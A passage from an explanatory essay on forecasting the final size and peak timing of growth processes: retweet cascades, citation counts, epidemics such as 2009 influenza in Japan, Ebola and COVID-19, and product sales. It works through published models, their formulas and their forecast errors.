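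| Observation window | Median error, Zhao and colleagues | Median error, retest | Mean error, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | – | 75% | 261% |
| 10 minutes | 25% | 35% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 15% | 25% | 51% |

Zhao and colleagues forecast a post's final count only once it had 50 retweets, and half of the posts they used for fitting ended with 110 or fewer. Posts had therefore often received a large part of their final count before the first forecast, which may explain why their errors are lower than those in the retest.

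The mean errors are much larger than the medians because a few forecasts were enormously too high. The means also leave out posts without a forecast, so performance on fast-growing posts was worse than the table shows.

Mishra and colleagues required n to be below one when fitting their own model. After five minutes, the model still gave no forecast for 302 posts, probably because the fitted n ended up at the limit. SEISMIC gave none for 507. The forecasts from Mishra's model tended to be too high, so the researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to multiply each predicted remainder by a factor learned from past posts. This reduced the mean error after five minutes to 36%, compared with 261% for SEISMIC.

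A separate model without a self-exciting process did about as well using summaries of the retweet times, the users' follower counts and their past success. On tweets about news, each model had a mean error of 17% after an hour, and combining them reduced it to 11%. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from comparison with past posts. Requiring n to be below one also means assuming that a post's explosive growth is already over.

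### Ranges and fixed horizons

Even if n is known exactly, the final count is uncertain. For a chain that starts with one share, the probability of ending with exactly k shares is

(kn)^(k−1) e^(−kn) / k!,

which statisticians call the Borel distribution. With n = 0.9, the average chain has ten shares, but 41% of chains end with the first share and more than half have no more than two. A few very long chains account for the high average.

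Kong, Rizoiu and Xie extended this to partly observed posts in *Exploiting Uncertainty in Popularity Prediction of Information Diffusion Cascades*. The number of pending shares is random, and each starts its own chain, so adding up the possibilities gives a probability for every final count. For the invented post with 100 expected pending shares, the remaining count averages 500 if n is 0.8, 1,000 if it is 0.9 and 2,000 if it is 0.95. The standard deviations are 112, 316 and 894, so the uncertainty grows faster than the average as n approaches one.

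Kong and colleagues learned typical values of n from 12.7 million small chains of tweets about YouTube videos, all of which had already ended. They then gave each new post the value that best matched its first minutes. Their predictions improved on SEISMIC's by more after one minute of data than after ten. However, their method uses the Borel distribution, which requires n to be at most one, so it cannot treat a new post as explosive either.

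Another solution is to forecast the count at a fixed time. Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2022), in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, did this for views of Facebook posts. If the effect of each view fades exponentially, the expected number of new views within a time d is

current rate × (1 − e^(−αd))/α,

where α (alpha) is the speed at which the expected rate declines. A post with 100 views an hour and an α of 0.2 per hour would get about 226 more views in three hours and 500 in total.

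The same algebra works for a growing post, for which α is negative. With α = −0.2, the post would get about 410 views in the next three hours and 60,000 in the next 24. The forecast is finite at any fixed time but useful only for as long as growth can plausibly continue at the same rate.

Haimovich and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, used decision trees instead of extrapolating in this way. They trained one set of trees on 1,889 features of the post, its page and its audience to predict growth over a reference period, such as one day, and used a second set to predict α. The formula then converts the reference forecast to any other period. For posts less than a day old, the median error for the final count was 45%, compared with 67% for a version of SEISMIC adapted to Facebook.

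Their estimates of α are always positive, so the predicted rate falls from the moment of the forecast. If a post has not yet peaked, the trees can still predict the reference count correctly, because they were trained on similar posts, but the predicted path to that count will have the wrong shape.

### Fitness, immediacy and longevity

Citations also feed on themselves, since a paper that others cite often is easier to find. In the model of Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, the rate of new citations is proportional to the number so far, to the paper's fitness, meaning how strongly its research community responds to it, and to a factor that describes how its novelty wears off. The resulting count after time t is

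C = m (e^(λ Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1).

The constant m is the average length of a reference list, which they set to 30. Each paper has three numbers of its own:

- relative fitness, λ (lambda), is its appeal compared with other papers
- immediacy, μ (mu), determines how long it takes to reach its peak
- longevity, σ (sigma), determines how slowly interest declines

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from zero to one as the paper ages. The ultimate number of citations is therefore

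m (e^λ − 1),

and depends only on fitness. It is 52 for a fitness of 1, 192 for 2 and 573 for 3. Unlike the self-exciting forecast, it is never infinite, but a moderate error in λ can make it absurdly large.

Wang, Song and Barabási fitted the model to the first five years of citations for physics papers published in the 1960s. Thirty years after publication, 6.5% of the papers had citation counts more than two standard deviations from the forecast. A bell curve would give about 5%, so the stated uncertainty was about right, although the ranges may have been wide.

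They also compared the new model's typical forecasts for year 30 with those from the logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves. All three curves gave forecasts that were too low, with either five or ten years of data, because citations decline more slowly than these curves do. The new model did better, and improved visibly with ten years of data. But they acknowledge that it cannot predict revivals, such as the renewed citations of superconductivity papers after the discoveries of the 1980s.

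### The dispute over short histories

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* and got a λ above 10 and a μ above 5 for 14.75% of papers. A λ of 10 implies more than 660,000 citations. If time is in years, as the threshold suggests, a μ of 5 means a paper takes about 148 years to get the bulk of its citations. They reported that the errors were so large that using the early count itself as the forecast worked better.

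An invented example shows how this can happen. Paper A has λ = 2, μ = 2 and σ = 1, and Paper B has λ = 4, μ = 2.79 and σ = 1.26, with time in years for both.

| Citations after | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 2 |
| 2 years | 6 | 6 |
| 3 years | 13 | 13 |
| 4 years | 21 | 21 |
| 5 years | 30 | 30 |
| 30 years | 159 | 437 |
| Ultimately | 192 | 1,608 |

The two papers differ by only one citation in their first five years. Paper A peaks in about its sixth year, while B keeps accelerating for more than two decades. A higher fitness and a later peak offset each other in the early data, just as a higher ceiling and slower growth do for a logistic curve. A slight error in the best fit can therefore produce extreme values for both fitness and peak time.

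The model's developers replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014). They attributed the errors to overfitting, in which a model follows chance variations in the data too closely, and argued that standard methods can prevent it. They also wrote that the model can identify the papers at risk, and that it predicts better than the early count with or without such a correction. The two sides may partly be describing different things, because the reply refers to large mean errors, and a few very wrong forecasts can make the mean error large even when most forecasts are good, as with SEISMIC.

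Shen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes*, addressed this problem by modelling the arrival of each citation and adding a prior, a statement of which parameter values are plausible before a given paper's citations are counted. A paper with few citations then gets an estimate close to the typical value, and its own history counts for more as citations accumulate. They chose a conjugate prior, which allows the estimate to be updated with simple formulas. In their tests on citation data, the method consistently beat existing ones.

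*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) applied the citation formula to AI models and again found extreme values. Developers share such models on the website Hugging Face, and the researchers counted each model's fine-tuned versions, which are versions that others had trained further for a particular use. With m set to one, a fitness of 21 implies more than a billion versions. Among the 50 models with the most versions, ten had a fitness above 30,000, and the fit failed for another ten.

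Bhandari and colleagues fitted the curves to the available history and did not test early forecasts of the number of versions against later counts. They also forecast downloads for several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. From 20 days of data, they predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. They did not compare these forecasts with the outcomes either.

### Fifty years of citations

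In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) tested the citation model over a longer period, following 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years. They chose only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, which excluded the papers with the least early data, for which the fits are most likely to go wrong.

One study sorted papers into four classes by how their citations were spread over time. Papers in the fastest class got more than half of their 50-year total in the first two years, while those in the slowest got about 7%. The classes had similar numbers of citations after two years, but after 50 years the slowest class had the most, and a paper in it had about a 60% chance of being among the top tenth of the whole sample. Early counts therefore did not identify the papers that would eventually be cited most.

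Reia and Fontanari then fitted the model of Wang, Song and Barabási to the first ten years of data. For the fastest class, just over a third of the papers, the best forecast was that they would receive no further citations. For the other three classes, the model clearly did better than that forecast. This supports the reply to the critics, at least for papers with ten years of data and a reasonable number of early citations.

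In the slowest class, the model still missed the 50-year count by about 40% on average. Citations to these papers typically keep accelerating until about 20 years after publication, a decade after the forecaster's data end. Reia and Fontanari call such forecasts "basically useless". That seems too harsh for an average miss of 40% over four decades, but it is fair if the purpose is to identify the most influential papers early. The classes would not help with that, because they can only be assigned in hindsight.

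## How did forecasts of real epidemics change once the peak had passed?

For the 2009 influenza pandemic in Japan, one model forecast a final count of 2.7 billion cases from data up to six weeks before the peak, and 18.3 million from data up to the peak. The actual count was 20.3 million. Nishiura (2011) made both forecasts after the pandemic, in *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model*. The improvement can't be explained by a difference in model or epidemic, because both were the same for the two forecasts.

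### Four forecasts of one epidemic

The data are weekly estimates of influenza cases, based on reports from 4,800 hospitals. Cases peaked in late November 2009, in week 21 counting from the week that ended on 5 July (week 0).

The model multiplies each week's cases by a growth factor to get the next week's. As in the SIR model, growth slows as susceptible people run out. Nishiura assumed that one round of infection takes 2.7 days, so a week contains about 2.6 rounds. With a reproduction number of 1.14, cases initially grow by about 40% a week. The model has only two unknowns, the initial reproduction number, R, and the initial number of susceptible people, S. The final count is zS, where z is the share of susceptible people who eventually catch the disease and solves

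1 − z = e^(−zR).

| Forecast made in | Estimated S | Forecast of weekly cases | Forecast final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 15, six weeks before the peak | 11.3 billion | 230 to 283 million at the peak | 2.7 billion |
| Week 18, three weeks before | 39 million | 1.2 to 1.9 million at the peak, too low overall | about 11 million |
| Week 21, at the peak | 75 million | all later counts inside the 95% intervals | 18.3 million |
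| Week 24, three weeks after | 72 million | all later counts inside the 95% intervals | 17.5 million |

The paper gives a final count of 57.3 million for week 18. This must be an error, because it exceeds the estimated number of susceptible people and the text describes the forecast as too low. The 11 million in the table comes from applying Nishiura's equations to his estimates.

The estimate of R stayed between 1.14 and 1.18 on all four dates, but the largest estimate of S was almost 300 times the smallest. This fits Baek and colleagues' theorem that the growth parameters are easy to estimate and the population size is hard. With an R of 1.14, growth stops when about 12% of susceptible people have been infected, and the model can estimate S only once growth has begun to slow. A slowdown for some other reason, such as a school holiday, would make the estimate of S too small, which may explain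 the low forecast in week 18.

Nishiura then repeated the week 15 forecast with S fixed at 83 million, the estimate from the whole epidemic, which reduced the average weekly error by a factor of about 500. With this S, the formula above gives a final count of about 22 million, or between 12 and 29 million given the uncertainty in R. A forecaster in week 15 could not have known this value of S, but would have known that Japan had about 120 million people. Using that as an upper limit for S gives a final count of about 30 million, which is 50% too high. The original forecast was 130 times too high.

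Most of the improvement in the weekly forecasts came before the peak. The average error fell by a factor of about 350 between weeks 15 and 18, and by another factor of three by week 21. This average makes the later forecasts look somewhat better than they were, because it covers all 44 weeks, including those already in the observation window, for which the model had to predict only one week ahead.

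The forecast of the final count was 10% too low at the peak and 14% too low three weeks later. Even with the complete data, the model's estimate was 7% too low, so part of the error came from the model itself.

The intervals are weaker evidence of success than they seem. For the weekly counts, Nishiura tried 1,000 combinations of R and S and kept the most extreme results, which makes the intervals wide. For the final count, the interval at the peak was 10.5 to 26.1 million and contained the true value. But in week 15 the same method gave 2.58 to 2.77 billion, a range of about ±4%. The plausible values of S then ran from zero to 26 trillion, so the calculation evidently left out the uncertainty in S.

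### Ebola and the assumption of exponential growth

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015 ended with 28,610 reported infections. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) report in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* that most models overestimated both its peak and its final size. Early in the epidemic, forecasters had only national case counts, which seemed to grow exponentially, with a reproduction number between about 1.5 and 2.5, so the long-range projections published in September 2014 were very pessimistic. Weekly cases peaked around the start of October.

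District figures became public only in November, after the main surge. They showed many local outbreaks that started at different times and slowed after a few rounds of infection, a pattern that was not visible in the national totals.

A simple formula for slower growth is

rate = r C^p,

where C is again the cumulative count and p lies between zero and one. If p is one, growth is exponential. In an invented example, an epidemic has 1,000 cases so far and 100 new ones a day.

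| Days ahead | Cumulative cases if p = 1 | Cumulative cases if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,010 | 1,850 |
| 30 | 20,100 | 7,180 |
| 60 | 403,000 | 21,300 |

The two forecasts differ by less than 10% after a week and by a factor of 19 after two months. Neither curve has a peak or a ceiling, so the formula alone cannot forecast a final count. But a forecaster who assumes the wrong kind of growth will make large errors long before the peak.

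In the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic among British livestock, it took about 20 days of data to tell the two apart. Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, fitted this formula to the daily number of newly infected farms. With 10 to 15 days of data, p could have been anything from about 0.5 to 1. With 20 days or more, the estimate settled near 0.6. The formula then gave useful forecasts for the next ten days, while forecasts from an exponential curve got steadily worse.

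The epidemic peaked on day 43. For forecasts around and after the peak, Shanafelt and colleagues used a version of the Richards curve, which levels off at a maximum. The curve's ten-day forecasts improved as they added data from after the peak, but it missed much of the epidemic's long tail, especially after day 70. During the last 140 days, officials recorded an average of three infected farms a day, or about 420 farms, a fifth of the final count of 2,026. After the peak, a forecaster could therefore have predicted the next ten days well and still have underestimated the total.

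### A moving ceiling in Brazil

Martinez, Aragon and Nunes (2020), in *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic*, fitted the Richards curve to COVID-19 cases in two Brazilian states, São Paulo and Ceará. They used data up to 8 July 2020 and then repeated the fit with shorter series. The July fits matched past cases closely:

| State | Fitted ceiling | Fitted peak date |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 2,276,152 cases | 28 August 2020 |
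| Ceará | 221,367 cases | 16 June 2020 |

The forecast ceiling and peak date had shifted widely as the data grew. For Ceará, the ceilings varied so much that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. Reported cases dipped in both states around 28 May, probably because of delays in diagnosis or reporting, and fits made then wrongly suggested that the peak was near, but reports later jumped. In Ceará, the 10 June forecast was more pessimistic than the 29 June one.

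A few days of late or missing reports were enough to move the forecast in either direction, so forecasts were not simply wrong before the peak and accurate after it. Martinez and colleagues describe an experiment by Faranda and colleagues, who replaced only the last data point for Britain, France and Italy with a random number and got widely different curves.

Martinez and colleagues did not compare the forecast ceilings with later case counts, so their study measures how unstable the forecasts were but not how accurate. They conclude that such curves are better for describing an epidemic after it has subsided than for forecasting it. They consider short-term forecasts from the same curves more reliable, though still sensitive to the latest figures.

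### Millions of forecasts, a few weeks ahead

The largest evaluations of epidemic forecasts cover many more cases, but they score forecasts of daily or weekly counts up to four weeks ahead, not forecasts of final counts. If a wave has the predicted size but arrives two weeks late, the weekly forecasts can be badly wrong even though the forecast of the final count is right. Weekly forecasts can also be accurate when the forecast of the final count is wrong, as with foot-and-mouth disease. The evaluations are still useful because the forecasts were made in real time, and they show whether forecasters recognised a surge or a peak and how much uncertainty they allowed for.

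In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases for the nation, states and counties. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the reported number of cases. At the start of the winter 2020 wave, this was true across the states even for one-week forecasts from the ensemble, which combines many models. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

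Lopez and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that uses the latest weekly count as its forecast for future weeks. Only seven of 22 models beat it at state level. While cases were rising or falling, the baseline did better than most models only because its prediction intervals were wider.

The forecasts were generally too low while cases were rising and too high while cases were falling. Forecasts for weeks at the peak often still predicted an increase. Accuracy was worst during growth and second worst during the decline.

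In this study, the researchers classified each forecast afterwards by the phase of the week being forecast. Some forecasts for the decline were therefore made before the peak, which may explain part of their error. The same percentage error also affects a forecast of the final count less during the decline, because fewer cases are still to come.

Australian researchers evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily COVID-19 cases in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*. Their ensemble tended to predict substantially larger peaks than those that occurred. This can be consistent with the American finding that most models' forecasts for peak weeks were too low, because the two studies sort forecasts differently. The Australian study sorts them by the date they were made, and the forecasts that tended to be too high were made within a week of a peak.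 Many of the days they covered were during the decline, a period for which the American forecasts were also too high. Forecasters in both countries seem to have been slow to predict changes in the trend.

The best model also changed at the peak. During the 2020 wave in the state of Victoria, one team's forecasts had an average error 37% larger than the ensemble's before the peak and 31% smaller after it. The upper range of that team's forecasts allowed for continued exponential growth before the peak, and afterwards the forecasts correctly predicted a sustained decline. In this wave, choosing a model at the peak for its recent accuracy would have been a mistake.

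### Recent influenza seasons

American influenza forecasts show a similar pattern, although officials took far fewer measures against influenza than against COVID-19. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts of weekly hospital admissions. The table shows the ensemble's coverage for the 2022–23 season, when admissions rose steeply to a peak in early December.

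| Forecast for | Average coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage in the worst week |
|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | 86% | 29% |
| Four weeks ahead | 78% | 15% |

Each week's coverage is the share of states and territories whose count fell inside the interval. A surge tends to hit many states at once, so misses in different states are not independent. Average coverage was higher than coverage during surges because the intervals did much better in quieter weeks. Only one model kept its coverage above 80% from October to January. It relied on human judgement and submitted too few forecasts for the main comparison.

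Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, followed the ensemble through two more seasons. In their data, its 95% intervals for states and territories contained 81% of observed values in 2022–23, 92% in 2023–24 and 91% in 2024–25. Average coverage can therefore be good even in a season with several peaks and rapid changes, as 2024–25 had. However, these figures exclude the first weeks of each season, which the researchers used to train alternative ensembles. In 2022–23, those weeks included much of the rise before the peak.

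The alternatives to the standard ensemble gave more weight to models that had recently done well. While admissions were rising in both 2023–24 and 2024–25, the best alternative predicted higher national admissions than the standard ensemble and came closer to the actual figures. However, a different weighting method performed best in each season.

The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the 95% prediction intervals of most individual influenza models had poor coverage in 2024–25. The intervals were probably too narrow, although the most accurate model still had a smaller average error than the ensemble. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) reports that accuracy declined again in the 2025–26 season when admissions changed rapidly.

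Errors can cancel out in a total, as they did in a longer-range forecast for 2025–26. In August 2025, the CDC predicted that the combined peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) would be within 20% of the previous season's. The actual peak was 15% lower than the previous season's, at 16.6 admissions per 100,000 people in the busiest week. But the CDC had expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar to or higher than the previous one, and its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that it was less than half as high. The agency's COVID-19 scenarios predicted the timing of the peak to within about a week but overestimated its height, possibly because a large summer wave had left more people immune.

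### When the forecast or the response changes the outcome

Comparing forecasts made before and after an epidemic's peak overstates the benefit of seeing the peak if people changed their behaviour in between. In an invented example, a forecaster predicts 100,000 cases, a lockdown follows, and the final count is 40,000, so the forecast was 150% too high. Without the lockdown there would have been 80,000 cases, and the same forecast would have been only 25% too high. After the peak, the forecaster predicts 44,000, which is 10% too high. Most of the improvement comes from having data that reflect the lockdown, rather than from seeing the peak. In a real epidemic, nobody can observe how many cases there would have been without the lockdown.

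The forecast may itself prompt the response. Chowell and colleagues believe that dire early projections for Ebola probably helped bring about the strong international effort against it. They argue that early forecasts reaching more than a few weeks ahead are really scenarios, because forecasters cannot fully predict how people and governments will react. For example, in March 2020 a model from Imperial College London projected more than 500,000 deaths in Britain if the government took no action. The government did act, so the projection cannot be checked against the actual number of deaths.

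Official measures only partly explain why epidemics slow. In the Guinean district of Guéckédou, where the Ebola epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. Chowell and colleagues attribute this to people's own precautions and to the way Ebola spreads, mostly within families and other close contacts. An exponential model would have forecast too many cases there even without an international response. In the foot-and-mouth epidemic, bans on moving livestock began within days of the disease's discovery and probably helped to slow its growth. The nationwide cull began six days after the peak, so it cannot have caused the peak, but it may have shortened the decline.

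Changes in behaviour can also make early forecasts too low. When the Omicron variant arrived in Australia, the country was reopening after long restrictions, and the forecasts underestimated the size of the surge. They then put the peak about two weeks too late. School holidays had reduced contact between people, and a smaller share of infections was being reported. Two teams changed their assumptions about reporting and immunity to see if this would produce an earlier, smaller peak. But when they refitted their models to the cases so far, other parameters shifted to compensate, and the forecasts hardly changed. The teams knew that conditions had changed, but they could not estimate by how much from the case counts.

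After a peak, additional data sometimes helped forecasters predict another rise. In mid-June 2022, Australian cases were falling and forecasts predicted a further decline. The forecasters then received genetic data from New South Wales, which they used to estimate how much faster a new Omicron variant spread than the older ones. The next forecasts included this estimate and predicted a rise in every state and territory. Cases began to increase later that month and peaked in July.

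Forecasters rarely try to predict such changes. Of the 26 American models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only three assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. The Australian researchers accounted for policy afterwards, by counting a missed forecast as a success if the error was consistent with the likely effect of a policy decision. This is reasonable for forecasts meant to inform such decisions, but lenient. A lockdown should reduce cases, so almost any forecast that was made before one and proved too high could pass, unless the researchers also estimate the size of the lockdown's effect.

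Interventions cannot explain every large early error. Nishiura's model left out the public health measures in place in Japan in 2009, but no change in behaviour could explain a forecast of 2.7 billion cases in a country of about 120 million people.

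## How can the peak be estimated from partial data?

Before estimating the peak, a forecaster has to check whether it has already passed. If it has, only the decline is left to forecast.

A simple rule is to declare the peak passed once the rate has fallen a set percentage below its running maximum. The drawback is delay. For the invented post with 2,800 shares, the rate peaked at 520 on day five, but the rule could confirm this only after the rate had fallen far enough.

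| Required fall below the running maximum | First day that meets the rule | Share of the final count by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Day 6 | 73% |
| 20% | Day 7 | 85% |
| 50% | Day 8 | 93% |

A strict rule confirms the peak only when little is left to forecast. Krishnan and colleagues note that managers also recognise a sales peak only well after it has passed, so an estimate of its timing is useful even in the peak year.

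A loose rule is faster but gives more false alarms. Suppose people share a post at a steady average of 100 times an hour for 12 hours. By chance, hourly counts will typically vary by about 10, and the highest of the 12 will be around 116. About one hour in four will have a count of 93 or less, which is roughly 20% or more below that maximum. The rule would soon produce a false peak even though the sharing rate had not changed. At 10,000 shares an hour, chance alone would almost never cause this, so the required fall should depend on the size of the counts.

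Smoothing reduces the noise but adds delay. An average of the last seven days typically peaks about three days after the daily rate does. An average centred on each day has no such lag, but it needs counts from the following days, which the forecaster does not yet have.

### False peaks

Daily cycles can trigger the rule every night. If a post's underlying rate grows by 2% an hour but people share half as much at night, the rate will fall far below its running maximum each night and set a new record the next day. Comparing each hour with the same hour a day earlier solves this, since the rate will be about 60% higher, but it requires at least a day of data. Epidemic counts need a similar comparison by day of the week, because many clinics and laboratories report less at weekends.

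Later surges are harder to rule out. Sarkar, Guo and Shakarian (2018), in *Understanding and forecasting lifecycle events in information cascades*, tried to identify the period of fastest growth and the start of the final decline in 7,407 Weibo posts with more than 300 reshares each. The slope of the cumulative count was not enough, because one post could have several stretches with nearly the same slope, and the slope at the start of the decline varied widely between posts. They therefore used a self-exciting model to calculate the intensity of sharing, took its first local maximum as the period of fastest growth, and then looked for a later low point. They chose among the low points by requiring a minimum time since the fastest growth and a minimum increase in the count, and they learned both thresholds from 1,000 posts.

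The method works only in hindsight, because it defines the final decline as one from which sharing never recovers. It also excludes 1,483 posts, or 20%, most of which grew in steps or had not finished spreading within a month. A forecaster cannot exclude such posts, because a post that grows in steps looks like any other until its second step.

A forecaster can also track the wrong count. In January 2014, John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler of Princeton University posted *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, which used Google searches for Facebook to measure its use. Searches had been falling since around the end of 2012. Cannarella and Spechler fitted a version of the SIR model in which users leave through contact with people who have already left. The model had matched the rise and fall of searches for MySpace, an earlier social network. It predicted that Facebook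 would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017.

Facebook had about 1.2 billion monthly users at the end of 2013, 2.1 billion at the end of 2017 and nearly 3.1 billion at the end of 2023. Searches for the site fell not because people were leaving but because many were switching to the phone app, which they could open without searching. Facebook's data scientists replied with a parody that used similar methods to predict that Princeton would have no students by 2021.

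### Peak time from a fitted curve

If the rate is still rising, the forecaster can fit a growth curve and calculate where it peaks. For the Bass curve, the peak time depends only on the coefficients of innovation and imitation. The peak height is also proportional to the fitted ceiling, which is unstable in early data, so the time should be easier to estimate than the height.

Krishnan and colleagues tested only forecasts of when the peak would occur. They used annual sales of 18 products, from answering machines to smartphones, and made a forecast from the first five years of data, another from the first six, and so on up to the peak year. Of the resulting 146 series, they dropped 16 because the fit failed or because sales had started slowly and then suddenly taken off. Dropping these series probably makes the method look more reliable than it would be in practice.

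The iPhone forecasts show how misleading a fitted peak can be. In the table, year one is 2007, when Apple launched the phone, and annual sales peaked in year nine.

| Data up to | Year of the product's life | Estimated peak, in years from launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2013 | 7 | 6.1 |
| 2015 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 2018 | 12 | 9.0 |

Each estimate put the peak before the end of the data. A manager who trusted the curve in 2011 or 2013 would have wrongly concluded that iPhone sales had already peaked. The estimate reached nine years only with data from three years after the peak. Krishnan and colleagues nevertheless call the predictions for the iPhone and for Fitbit, a fitness tracker, quite close to the actual values. The paper gives Fitbit's actual peak as year seven in one place and year four in another. For both products, quarterly figures gave similar estimates to annual ones, so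 collecting data more often did not help.

The method did better for digital cameras. Using the three longest series, it estimated the peak at 10.7, 10.2 and 11 years, and the actual peak came in year 10. Krishnan and colleagues advise against using the two shorter series, because the estimates of the coefficient of innovation from those series were not statistically significant.

A proposed signal-to-noise ratio is meant to help managers decide when to trust an estimate. The signal is the logarithm of the ratio of peak sales to launch sales, both taken from the fitted curve. The noise is the typical deviation of actual sales from the curve, also on a logarithmic scale, multiplied by the square root of two. In a regression across the 130 remaining series, doubling this ratio was associated with an error in the peak time about a third smaller, and doubling the number of years with an error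 about 54% smaller. But every series ended at or before the peak, so longer series for a product also ended closer to it, and the regression does not separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of being closer to the peak.

They recommend a ratio of at least 19.6 for an error of about 10%. They warn that an estimate made below the recommended levels is likely to be off by around 50%. They derived these thresholds from the same 18 products and did not test them on others.

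Alaimo Di Loro, Divino and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting COVID-19 Incidence Indicators During the Italian First Outbreak*, used the Richards curve in a form that includes a parameter for the position of the peak:

C = b + A / (1 + 10^(h(T − t)))^s.

Here b is the starting level, A is the total increase, h sets the speed, s sets the asymmetry and T is the position parameter. However, the rate peaks at T only when s is one. Setting the slope of the rate to zero gives the general result:

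peak time = T + log₁₀(s)/h.

With h = 0.02 per day and s = 3, cases double about every five days at first, and the peak comes 24 days after T. Treating T as the date of the peak would make the estimate too early by that amount.

They fitted the curve's daily increases to daily counts because cumulative counts are not independent, as each includes all the earlier ones. They also allowed for a low, steady number of cases after the wave, which can otherwise distort the whole fit. The Italian authorities recorded each case and death on the day they were notified of it, sometimes weeks after the first symptoms or the death. The fitted peak is therefore the peak in notifications, and infections must have peaked earlier.

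### Extrapolating the fall in growth

A forecaster can track how quickly growth is slowing instead of fitting the cumulative count. Andrew Harvey and Paul Kattuman proposed this for COVID-19 in *Time Series Models Based on Growth Curves With Applications to Forecasting Coronavirus* (2020), using a method that needs only the daily counts.

Let g be the relative growth, which is the number of new events per day divided by the count so far, C. The rate is g × C. Its proportional change is therefore the proportional change in C, which is g, plus the proportional change in g. If g is falling by a proportion d per day, then

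relative growth of the rate = g − d.

The rate rises while g is larger than d and peaks when they are equal. This is true of any smooth curve. The Gompertz curve is special because its d never changes, so relative growth after t days is g e^(−dt). Setting this equal to d gives

days until the peak = ln(g/d)/d.

The final count follows from the same expression. The logarithm of the count increases by the relative growth each day, and the area under g e^(−dt) from now on is g/d. Therefore

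final count = current count × e^(g/d).

The earlier formula for the Gompertz curve gives a peak height of d/e times the final count, where d is the r in that formula. Suppose an outbreak has 10,000 cases and 2,000 new ones a day, so g is 0.20.

| | d = 0.05 | d = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Days until the peak | 28 | 40 |
| New cases per day at the peak | 10,000 | 21,800 |
| Final count, as a multiple of today's | 55 | 148 |
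| Final count | 546,000 | 1,484,000 |

Lowering d by 20% delays the peak by 45%, more than doubles its height, and multiplies the final count by 2.7. A forecaster can therefore have a fair idea of when the peak will come but almost no idea how large the final count will be.

It is difficult to tell a d of 0.05 from one of 0.04. Suppose the forecaster knows today's g exactly, but each day's measurement of it has a random error of about 10%. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of g over two weeks then gives a 95% range for d of about ±0.013. If the best estimate is 0.05, the peak could be anywhere from 18 to 46 days away, and the final count anywhere from 24 to 222 times today's. A longer history would not help much here, because this curve had only about 170 cases two weeks ago, and smaller counts are noisier.

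The choice of curve can matter even more. A logistic curve with a growth constant of 0.25 that has reached 20% of its ceiling also has a g of 0.20 and a d of 0.05 today, but its d rises as it approaches the ceiling. It will peak in 5.5 days, compared with 28 for a Gompertz curve, and its final count will be 5 times today's, compared with 55 times. A plot of the logarithm of g over time is straight for a Gompertz curve and bends downward for a logistic one, but the bend is hard to see in a short, noisy series.

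Harvey and Kattuman let d change over time and give recent days more weight, so their estimate can adapt when, for example, a lockdown makes growth fall faster. The method is therefore more flexible than a fixed Gompertz curve, but its estimate of d depends mainly on fewer days. It can also predict a peak that never comes. In the Spanish scenario that Castro and colleagues considered most likely, the lockdown only slowed the epidemic, but the formula would still have given a peak date while growth was falling.

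### Peaks in news articles and posts

For online items, forecasters can estimate the peak using thousands of earlier items whose peaks are known. *Predicting the Shape and Peak Time of News Article Views*, by Keneshloo, Wang and colleagues, describes such a method, developed at The Washington Post using articles read in September and October 2014.

Some late peaks can be predicted before publication. When the articles were grouped by the shape of their views over time, views in one of the four groups rose and fell slowly. None of the articles in that group peaked within an hour of publication, and nearly 78% took more than four hours. A classifier identified 94% of the group using only information available before publication, such as the section, the author and how readers had viewed similar articles. About 73% of the articles it assigned to the group belonged there.

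To forecast the time of the peak, they then compared two approaches. The first used a set of classifiers to predict whether an article would peak within a given time. The second found the ten past articles most similar in content and fitted a smooth curve to the views of each. The curves included a daily cycle because people read less at night. The method then shifted each curve in time to best match the new article's views so far, and used the peak time of the closest curve as its forecast. It repeated the comparison as new views came in.

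| Forecast that the peak comes within | Share of such forecasts that were right, classifiers | The same, matching |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 19% | 48% |
| 1 hour | 28% | 47% |
| 2 hours | 36% | 65% |
| 3 hours | 41% | 68% |

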